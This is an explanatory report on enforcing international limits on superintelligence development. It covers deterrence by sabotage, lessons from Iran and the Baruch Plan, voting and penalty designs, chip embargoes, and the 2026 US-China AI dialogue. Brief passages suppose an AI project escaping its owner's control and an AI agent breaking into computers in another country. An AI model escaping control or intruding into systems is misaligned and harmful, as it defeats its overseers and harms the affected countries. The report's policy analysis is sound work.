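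Arnold worries about what happens if each side fears the other is close to superintelligence. A government that thinks its rival is about to attack may decide to attack first, and the rival knows this. Mazarr and his colleagues called the possible result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. They have a point, since a frightened government can order an attack without a published doctrine. But they also claim that MAIM would make the race more stable, and their measures for doing so depend on each side seeing what the other is doing.

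In its essay, MIRI argues that this plan is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can observe more easily. That would be closer to nuclear safeguards, which track uranium long before it is in a bomb. An earlier line would also restrict much harmless AI, and governments would probably accept it only as part of a negotiated agreement.

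Mazarr doubts that any single moment will give a country reason to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no country will suddenly become helpless. He also sees no sign that American or Chinese leaders think they are approaching such a moment. If he is right, the risk of an attack is lower, but Israel bombed the Osirak reactor despite its slow progress, before it became too dangerous to hit. A government could reason the same way about a rival about to move its data centers underground.

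Delaney has tried to put numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

So he thinks there is about a one in four chance that MAIM would slow AI substantially. His figures also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's rough guesses, and he expects others to disagree. But they suggest that anyone who hopes for the peaceful outcome should also expect a substantial risk that the United States will not back down.

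### What Iran's experience suggests about MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja made their comparison with Iran in September 2025, before the second war. Few other writers seem to have used the strikes on Iran to test MAIM, although the case is directly relevant.

The attacks on Iran's nuclear program support the claim in "Superintelligence Strategy" that states will act against AI projects that threaten them. Iran's enemies began with sanctions, sabotage and cyberattacks and later bombed its nuclear sites, which is roughly the sequence that the paper describes for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

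Iran's case is much less encouraging about deterrence. Iran kept enriching uranium despite living under the threat of attack for well over a decade. It never built a bomb, and the threat may have helped to dissuade it, but the threat did not keep Iran far enough from a bomb to satisfy Israel. If a government preparing an AI recursion behaved like Iran, it would stop just short of starting one, and its rivals would have to decide whether to trust it not to go further.

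The strikes also left the attackers knowing less about Iran's program. Similarly, a rival that bombed an AI data center could expect the project's survivors to continue in secret, with copies of the same models and a stronger motive to finish.

MAIM requires governments to stay open to inspection and vulnerable to attack. According to Delaney, an American government that wanted the arrangement to work would build data centers in remote places and stop short of the highest level of computer security so that rivals could see in. Iran showed inspectors its main enrichment plants, and Israel and the United States later bombed those plants. A government that remembers this will want very strong assurances before it tells its rivals where its most important AI systems are.

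RAND's researchers recommend nearly the opposite for the United States. Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and protect their facilities so that a first strike would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, similarly propose making the American AI industry more resilient without slowing it down. This removes much of the incentive to strike, but it also gives up the restraint on AI development that MAIM was meant to provide. If a project escaped its owner's control, a well-protected data center would be harder for everyone else to shut down. Mazarr's plan relies on research into control and on a society resilient enough to absorb accidents, which may be enough if the accidents are moderate.

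## How could an AI agreement avoid leaving enforcement to single states?

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to deal with violators even when a powerful government objects. The nuclear cases show several ways enforcement can fail. Each suggests a remedy, though every remedy has a drawback.

| What went wrong | Possible remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA Board found Syria and Iran in noncompliance, and little followed | Penalties that start unless members vote to stop them | Less room to bargain; false alarms bring penalties too |
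| The violator had a protector on the Security Council | Votes without a veto, in which the accused takes no part | The strongest states may refuse to join |
| Governments kept evidence about Al Kibar from inspectors | A duty to give inspectors the evidence before acting | Exposed sources; lost surprise |
| Bombing set off the loss of inspections in Iran | Penalties short of force; protection for declared sites | A violator may use the extra time |

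The veto problem would be worse for an AI agreement, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, could veto Security Council action against themselves. Syria and Iran had to depend on Russia and China to protect them.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

Governments argued over the same question for atomic energy in 1946. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts it among several early proposals to hand the technology to an international organization, which would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place.

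Baruch's plan built on a US government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which relied mainly on early warning. If a country seized the international plants on its soil, the others would know at once and have time to respond. Baruch also wanted punishment to be certain. He told the UN that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, though the veto would remain for everything else.

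The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and the Security Council's permanent members would keep their veto over enforcement. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

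The Soviet Union had few allies at the UN in 1946, so Washington would probably have led any majority vote there. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviets would also have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a study concluding that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement the American position. It also cites a warning by Boudreaux that an AI proposal which locks in one nation's lead will not look fair to that nation's rivals.

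The veto clause probably did not cause the plan to fail by itself, since Stalin was already building a bomb. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier report, thought the clause added little because a great power caught making bombs would be close to war however the vote went. He was probably right about great powers, but voting rules can still matter for weaker violators and for penalties well short of war.

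### Penalties agreed in advance

An AI agreement could specify penalties in advance so that findings of violations have consequences. The penalties would take effect, say, 30 days after a finding unless a majority voted to stop them. The 2025 snapback of UN sanctions on Iran used the same idea to prevent Russia or China from blocking the sanctions with a veto.

The World Trade Organization has a similar rule. Its members can reject a ruling in a trade dispute only if all of them agree, including the winner. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeals body has been unable to hear cases, though losing countries can still appeal to it. Russia and China likewise kept the sanctions committee on Iran without a chair. An AI agreement would therefore need default appointments too, perhaps by letting the head of the inspectorate fill any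 post that members leave empty.

Automatic penalties are risky when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 data centers, of which four are cheating. They catch 90% of the cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of the honest operators:

- correct accusations: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6
- false accusations: 196 × 0.05 = 9.8

Only about 27% of the accusations would be correct. Automatic penalties are therefore better suited to violations that are easy to establish, such as refusing to admit inspectors or failing to declare a large data center. A board should still judge what a company was training, after hearing from the company's government.

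The most detailed draft of an AI agreement simplifies one of these judgments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would cap the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Any unauthorized development that breaks the draft's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

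That presumption would avoid the kind of dispute over intentions that lasted years in Iran's case. It would also treat a careless company like a government trying to dominate the world. This makes sense as grounds for stopping a training run, but it is a poor basis for attacking anyone.

Automatic penalties also have political drawbacks. The IAEA Board delayed its referral of Iran partly to leave room for talks, and a fixed timetable would rule out such a delay. Governments might also refuse to vote for a finding of noncompliance if they knew that sanctions would follow.

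### Votes without a veto

The IAEA Board makes findings by simple majority. An AI agreement could use the same rule for penalties and bar the accused state from voting. But the United States and China would be very unlikely to accept one vote each among perhaps 150 members.

Weighted voting is a common compromise. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on economic size. The United States has about 16.5% of them, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 85%. An AI agreement might base votes on each member's share of advanced chips.

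Suppose the United States has 50 votes, China has 20 and all other countries together have 30. Suppose also that the accused state cannot vote and that a penalty needs 60% of the remaining votes. A penalty against China would need 48 of 80 votes, so the United States could impose it alone. A penalty against the United States would need 30 of 50 votes, so China would need ten votes from other countries. China would see this much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Also requiring a majority of member states would prevent the United States from acting alone, but it would give smaller countries more power over the United States than it might tolerate.

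The MIRI draft, by contrast, keeps the veto. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could make new decisions only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Since the Executive Council approves "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, either country could apparently block one on its own territory.

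The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as a model for these inspections, has a stronger rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The draft uses vetoes well in one respect. A training run of more than 10²² FLOP could start only with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a deadlock would stop the training, whereas a deadlock at the Security Council stops the penalty. An agreement that requires permission for dangerous work therefore relies less on votes to punish violators, although a government that trains a model in secret will not ask for permission.

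### Cutting off chips

An AI agreement could also include steps short of force that are specific to the technology. It might proceed like this:

1. The inspectorate orders a pause in the suspicious training run.
2. The home government fines the company or closes the project.
3. Members stop selling the country advanced chips and the machines that make them.
4. They cut off its access to rented computing abroad.
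5. They impose wider trade and financial sanctions.

The MIRI draft contains versions of several of these. Its technical body could pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities. Each member would also have to set penalties for its own researchers and companies, since the first violator is as likely to be a company as a government. Countries outside the agreement would be denied AI chips altogether.

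A chip embargo could be powerful, since few companies can make the best chips, but it would not affect chips that a country already has. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in around a week. The training ban they propose begins at 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times as much, so a country that already had about 1,600 such chips, costing roughly $50 million, could reach it in the same time despite an embargo.

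Breaking the limit would not by itself be catastrophic, because the draft leaves a margin for error by setting it slightly below the computing used for leading models of August 2025. An embargo could still stop a violator from going on to build much larger models.

The threat is weaker against China because the United States already limits its chip purchases without any agreement. The Commerce Department tightened those limits again on 16 November 2026, including for Chinese users of data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy, as it tried to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind. Donald Trump said, "China makes chips too." To use chips as leverage, a supplier has to sell them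 to countries that comply, and Washington is reluctant to sell them to China.

### Evidence before action

An AI agreement could avoid a repeat of Al Kibar by requiring members to give their evidence to the inspectorate before acting against another country. Inspectors would then demand access within a fixed time, perhaps 48 hours, and a refusal would count as a violation.

The MIRI draft would partly avoid leaving enforcement to single states. A member that discovers a training run above the limits must report it to the technical body, which would also collect intelligence from governments and protect whistleblowers. But for countries outside the agreement, the draft only encourages members to cooperate in detecting dangerous work. That leaves a gap, because these countries will not have agreed to inspections and so may be the most likely to be attacked.

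Governments have good reasons to withhold evidence. A satellite image may reveal how good the satellite is, and an inside source could be killed if exposed. Inspectorates also leak, as the IAEA did when Iran obtained its confidential documents. Sharing evidence only with a small group of cleared inspectors could reduce the risk but not remove it.

The accused state would also get a warning. Israel feared that Syria would use such a warning to protect its reactor. A developer could not easily move thousands of chips within the 48 hours, but it could copy a model to another site. The duty would therefore work better for finding hidden data centers than for seizing a finished model.

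A duty to present evidence before attacking needs a penalty for states that ignore it. The agreement could suspend the voting rights of any member that broke this duty and require it to pay for the damage from its attack. The agreement should specify who assesses that damage, to avoid the vagueness of the redress clause in Resolution 487.

### Declared sites as targets

Under the MIRI draft, members would have 120 days to move all but small groups of AI chips into declared facilities. They would give the inspectorate a list of the chips' locations and quantities, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors might also have to be able to get from an international airport to each site within 12 hours.

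These rules would make cheating harder, but they would also give any state considering a strike a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because concentrated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". Governments that remember the bombing of Iran's declared plants are more likely to see it as a reason to hide some of their chips.

An agreement could forbid attacks on any declared site as long as inspectors had full access. India and Pakistan already have a pact against attacking each other's nuclear sites. A government that expelled the inspectors would lose the protection. However, a country could build up a large stock of chips under this protection and then leave the agreement. The members could reduce that danger by limiting how many chips any one site may hold, though inspectors would then have more sites to check.

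The agreement could also set rules for how inspectors return after an attack or an accident. For example, it could have inspectors store monitoring records outside the host country and require its government to give them a written inventory within days. Iran withheld the special report it was required to submit after the bombing, so this requirement would need an automatic penalty too.

### Who could use force?

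The AI proposals differ most over what happens when sanctions fail.

In Scher and colleagues' proposal, countries would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then "could escalate to other means at their disposal" to disrupt or slow the development of superintelligence. That phrase is broad enough to include cyberattacks and bombing. Their main account of enforcement gives the Security Council no part in the decision. Under Article I of their draft agreement, members must assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members against development in countries outside the agreement. The draft also provides for "Protective Actions" and includes a dispute-resolution process meant to limit them to what is necessary.

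The draft would therefore regulate self-help without abolishing it. Members would at least have agreed on the limits beforehand, whereas Israel had no such agreement when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. But two states can't sign away the rights that a country outside the agreement has under the UN Charter.

Proposals for an international AI agency concentrate on oversight. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium on dangerous AI development and cites two such proposals. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed an organization to oversee a moratorium on AI development above a certain amount of computing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the general model of an agency like the IAEA but left the enforcement rules open. If such an agency copied the IAEA Statute, it would report violations to the Security Council, where the United States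 and China could each veto a penalty against itself.

| Proposal | Role of the Security Council | Use of force |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Enforcement without a veto | Punishment required, but its form left to negotiation |
| Yudkowsky's 2023 article | None | Members bomb forbidden data centers |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | None in its main account of enforcement | Wording broad enough to allow it |
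| Agency copied from the IAEA | Receives reports and decides on penalties | Only if the Council authorizes it |

Another possibility is an international force. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that in 1944 American international lawyers discussed an air force that a world council could use immediately against an aggressor, but enthusiasm faded within months. An international force for AI would take the decision to strike away from single states, but the countries best able to supply its aircraft are also the most likely targets.

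Even a body without weapons looks unlikely for now. *Silicon Sovereigns* finds no political will to create anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention such an agency.

### Can anything bind the United States or China?

No voting rule can force the United States or China to obey. Either could ignore a penalty, leave the agreement or refuse to sign it. Cutting off chip supplies would work against most other countries, but the United States dominates chip design and China is building its own industry. Scher and colleagues accept this limit. They give both countries a veto because they don't expect an agreement without them, and they admit that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

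The usual reply is that the two countries would not need an outside enforcer if each preferred mutual restraint to a race. Cold War arms control worked this way. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Washington and Moscow verified each other's compliance, with no outside body to punish violations, and destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. START I, signed in 1991, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years.

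In place of punishment, these treaties relied on detection and the threat to withdraw. Suppose a government would gain *G* from cheating successfully and lose *L* if its rival caught it and went back to racing. If the chance of being caught is *d*, the government does better to comply when:

*d* × *L* > (1 − *d*) × *G*, or *d* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a state would gain 100 from an undetected violation and lose 50 if caught, inspectors would need to catch about two-thirds of violations to deter it. If the loss were only 10, they would need to catch about 91%.

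Each government's beliefs about superintelligence therefore matter more than the penalty clause. If leaders think, as MIRI does, that it would probably escape their control, they have little to gain by cheating, and modest inspections might be enough. If they think the winner would dominate the world, they have an enormous amount to gain, and the loser might be unable to retaliate once the race is over.

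States can also lose their shared interest in an agreement. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Its withdrawal was also enforcement by a single state, but it was lawful and killed nobody. For an agreement between the two leading AI powers, a right to withdraw after a short notice period may be the most realistic final penalty. It would give the other side a reason to comply only as long as that side valued the agreement.

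The reply is weaker for countries other than the United States and China. Those two might restrain each other and still bomb a smaller country that refused to join the agreement. If they agreed on the target, neither would veto a Security Council resolution. Britain, France or Russia still could, and other governments would then have to decide whether the strike was collective enforcement or self-help by two states.

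### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for incidents. Beijing used nearly identical wording but called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

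The channel is for accidents and emergencies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and both governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention enforcement.

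Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they were or how they would apply. Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China said AI should stay under human control but named no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the military understanding.

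As of the end of November 2026, the dialogue has no published limits on AI development and no published rules for enforcing them. The incident channel could still help prevent a mistaken attack if a government used it to ask about a suspicious data center before acting. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
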